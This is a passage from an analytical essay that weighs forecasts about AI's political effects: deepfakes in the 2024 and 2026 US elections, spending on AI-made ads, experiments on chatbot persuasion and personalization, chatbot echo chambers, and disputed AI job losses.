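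These counts miss many fakes. A few months before the US election, several research teams had each collected fewer than 100 examples, and a Purdue University collection going back to 2017 had just under 500. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* calls even that collection nowhere near representative. Fakes in private messages and on small accounts are especially hard to track. But a fake has to reach many people to swing a national election, and trackers are most likely to notice the fakes that spread widely. The *Financial Times* found that very little synthetic political content went viral anywhere in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Deepfakes had little impact on 2024 elections*.

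AI played a visible part in some campaigns. In Indonesia, the Golkar party posted a video in which an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, won the presidency soon afterward. Nobody has shown that the video helped, and few viewers could have believed that Suharto was still alive. NPR (2024) also quoted a broader complaint that AI had caused a "general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people gave up trying to tell what was true, but counting fakes cannot show whether this happened.

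The forecast for 2024 failed because convincing fakes did not appear in large numbers. The year therefore provided little evidence about how they would affect voters if they did. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues more broadly that people have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. The longer review behind it, *Don't Panic Yet*, adds that constant warnings could lower people's trust in democracy.

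### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, American campaigns were using AI heavily. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, looked for AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and checking the ads it had already collected. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives its early count. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published a later count in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The last figure below comes from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

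| | AI-made ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | — | $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | — |
| September 4, 2026 | at least 164 | just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million |
| November 12, 2026 | — | $187 million |

The project warned that its counts were too low. More thorough searching may explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to account for a factor of more than 3,000. People who had expected campaigns to take up AI in 2024 correctly predicted the increase but got its timing wrong.

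Some AI-made campaign ads were not meant to fool anyone. In January 2026, Ken Paxton's campaign for the US Senate released one in which his Republican rival John Cornyn danced with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, which Deseret News (2026) called obviously fabricated. Other ads were closer to what experts had feared. *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that a conservative nonprofit ran AI-made ads that distorted the words and positions of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cited a study that found more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that AI had made them.

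After the vote, NPR published a report titled *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI-made ads, but Republicans lost badly. Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won.

That rules out the strongest version of the forecast, in which the side with more fakes wins, but the ads may still have had an effect. They could have gained a candidate two points in a race the candidate still lost by five. A better test would randomly assign some voters or districts to see the ads and others not to, as researchers did with ordinary political ads on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Without such tests, the claim that seeing a fake changes votes is still an assumption. Two weeks after the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*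 that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open.

Kapoor and Narayanan had based their more skeptical forecast on the difficulty of getting people to see a fake. They argued that AI makes false material cheap to produce but does nothing to bring it an audience, and that the people most willing to believe it usually agree with it already. Their forecast did well in 2024, but a case from late 2026 fits it less well. OpenAI reported that October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to write news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that a researcher who studies such operations said the copy was convincing enough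 that legitimate outlets published it. Better writing thus helped the operatives reach the outlets' existing readers.

By the autumn of 2026, some experts had begun to worry instead that voters would start to doubt real recordings, as Walker (2026) describes in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Kapoor and Narayanan use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this doubt gives politicians, who can dismiss an embarrassing but genuine video as AI-made. Recordings are also hard to check. When the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Counts of fake ads do not measure whether voters have become more likely to reject genuine footage.

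### Persuasion by tailoring

Many researchers have worried that AI could learn about a person and then choose the arguments most likely to persuade them, a practice called *microtargeting*. This forecast is easier to test because researchers can give the same chatbot information about some people and withhold it for others.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which the journal *Science* later published. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues:

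1. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. They exchanged between two and ten messages with a model. In the treatment group, the researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.
3. Participants rated the statements again, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

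The four most advanced models in the last experiment shifted opinion substantially, by about 9 to 12 points. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

The researchers tested three ways of tailoring. They told the model how the participant had rated the issue and why. They trained models on earlier conversations labeled with the participants' opinions, age, gender, party and other traits. They also used a second model, trained on the same information, to pick the most promising reply. On average, tailoring by one of these methods added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and none of them ever added more than one point. Other changes mattered more:

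| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |

People who feared persuasive AI were therefore right about the effect but mostly wrong about how it would work. The models persuaded people by giving them many claims in a short time, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, a serious problem that someone watching only for misuse of personal data would miss.

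The small gain from personalization, 0.43 points, measures only what a profile adds to the conversation, because even the "untailored" models received the participants' replies. If a woman says she opposes a new rail line because of its cost, the model can respond with figures about cost without any other information about her. That is content chosen for one user, which counts as personalization in the broad sense. Part of the 2.94-point advantage of conversation over a written message may come from this kind of adjustment, although a conversation also has room for more facts.

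*How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes results in which AI led people to moderate their political views, but neither highly customized messages nor long exchanges with a chatbot worked better than one basic argument. These results differ from those above on the value of conversation, so it is still uncertain how much a conversation adds. Both sets of results give only weak support for a large gain from tailoring the argument.

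Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether tailored arguments change people's opinions, but not whether people outside a paid study would spend nine minutes with a campaign's chatbot. Participants had to send only two messages to be paid, and most continued past that, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. But they had signed up for a study, whereas a voter who gets a text message can ignore it.

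Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to have such a conversation, and each moves 10 points. Average opinion across the electorate then moves by 0.5 points. If 40% of that remains a month later, the lasting change is 0.2 points, and personalization accounts for less than 0.01 of it. The calculation also leaves out the opposing campaign, which may be using a chatbot to argue the opposite.

Campaigns can also use personal data to choose whom to contact and about what, rather than to change the argument. This experiment did not cover that use. A candidate might, for example, send a message about hospital closures only to people who live near a threatened hospital. Campaigns are beginning to build such systems. By May 2026, chatbots were sending candidates' talking points to voters in private text messages, Deseret News reported. In November, NPR's *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) predicted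 that data AI companies had gathered during the midterms would help them aim future ads at "hyper-specific audiences". That may well come true, but like Negroponte's forecast of the Daily Me, it is about delivery and can come true without the ads persuading anyone.

### Chatbots as echo chambers

A chatbot could create a tighter filter bubble than the search engine Pariser described. It gives one answer instead of ten links, and some chatbots remember what a user told them weeks before. If a chatbot learned that a man was conservative and adjusted its account of every political dispute to please him, he would see no other account on the screen to compare it with.

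Chatbots could divide a country in this way only if they adjusted the substance of their answers to users' politics, people relied on those answers, and the answers made people's opinions firmer or more extreme. The evidence so far covers some of these conditions.

Between February and August 2026, Brennan Center researchers presented popular chatbots with common falsehoods about American elections, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed reported that the chatbots consistently pushed back. A system that always agreed with its users would have accepted at least some of these claims.

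False claims about elections are an easy case, though, because journalists and courts have examined them thoroughly and AI companies have strong reasons to handle them correctly. A chatbot could correct a user about voting machines and still tell a conservative that tax cuts are wise and a liberal that they are reckless, since questions of value have no factual answer that would rule out either view.

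The persuasion experiments address the last link, whether a chatbot's answers change people's opinions. In the work Petrova describes, AI led people to moderate their views, which is the opposite of what an echo chamber does. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models positions to defend on a politically balanced set of issues, and the models moved people toward those positions. A chatbot that can moderate someone's opinion when a researcher asks it to could presumably also reinforce it. Because the chatbots in these experiments were following instructions, the results don't show what an ordinary chatbot does when a user asks about politics unprompted.

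An audit could test the adjustment with the method that Hannák and colleagues used on Google. Researchers would ask the chatbot the same questions from an account with a liberal history, one with a conservative history and two with no history. The blank accounts matter more than they did for search, because a chatbot often words the same answer differently each time. To measure the effect on opinions, researchers would have to randomly assign users to have memory on or off and follow them for months.

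Reliance on chatbots is growing, but trust in them is low. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, cited by Xinhua, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election information from an AI summary in a search engine. Only 1% called AI their most credible source of election information. People may be influenced by sources they do not trust much, but they are unlikely to replace all their other sources with one of them.

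The progressive group Run for Something launched a service that tracks what language models say about candidates and suggests ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told *The Atlantic*. If such efforts work, they would probably slant a model's answers in the same direction for all its users, conservative or liberal. That would be closer to what Gauthier and colleagues found on X than to the separate bubbles Pariser described.

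### What AI can do and how people respond

Each of these forecasts contains a claim about technology and a claim about society, and the claims about technology have held up better. Convincing fakes did become cheap to make, and chatbots did become persuasive. The forecasts were wrong, or remain untested, where they depended on campaigns using the tools, voters paying attention, and opinions or votes changing.

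The filter bubble forecast held up poorly, but that is no reason to doubt forecasts about what AI will be able to do, which are a different kind of claim from forecasts about how a country will use it. Pariser was mainly wrong about how much opposing news people would still see, and he was partly right about tailoring. Capabilities have often arrived sooner than experts expected. Language models could change a news story's slant within about fifteen years of Gentzkow and Shapiro ruling it out. In August 2024, AI tools had "fallen flat" in the few US campaigns that tried them, but by January 2026 a leading Senate campaign was showing voters a video made wholly or mostly by AI.

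Even for claims about society, the evidence from feeds may not transfer well to chatbots. A feed rearranges posts that other people wrote, mostly without meaning to change the reader's mind, whereas a chatbot can write an argument for one reader and answer objections to it. The shifts of 9 to 12 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found are not directly comparable with the small effects in the feed experiments, because participants rated particular statements right after a model had argued for them. But shifts of that size make it unsafe to assume that chatbots will have small effects because feeds did.

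More than a billion people use AI, and many of them use the same few models. A small slant in one of those models could reach more people than any newspaper or television channel does, and at about the same time. People in different camps might then shift their views in the same direction. Forecasts built around isolated individuals mostly don't address that possibility.

Chatbots also change faster than researchers can study them, so results from one year cannot establish how chatbots will affect opinion the next. The two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points came out less than eight months apart. The newest models in the experiment date from the first half of 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The figure for overall persuasion may therefore already be too low, and the figure for personalization could have changed as well.

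### An outcome without a settled cause

Another forecast is that AI will eliminate large numbers of office jobs. Those losses may be arriving, but their cause is still in dispute. Headlines from the autumn of 2026 conflicted, as shown on the *In the news* page of the Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies jobs and skills. In September, *The Economist* wrote that the jobs apocalypse was "postponed" and that an AI jobs boom had arrived. The same month, *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that Americans without college degrees were having one of their best job markets in years. In October, *Business Insider* wrote that white-collar business was thriving even as jobs dried up.

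A shortage of white-collar jobs would fit the forecast, but it would not show that AI caused the shortage. Higher interest rates or excessive hiring just after the pandemic could have the same effect.

Economists could estimate AI's share of the decline in hiring by comparing occupations in which AI can do much of the work with similar ones in which it cannot. They could also check whether hiring fell first and furthest at companies that had adopted AI. If hiring fell just as much at companies that barely used it, most of the decline would need another explanation.
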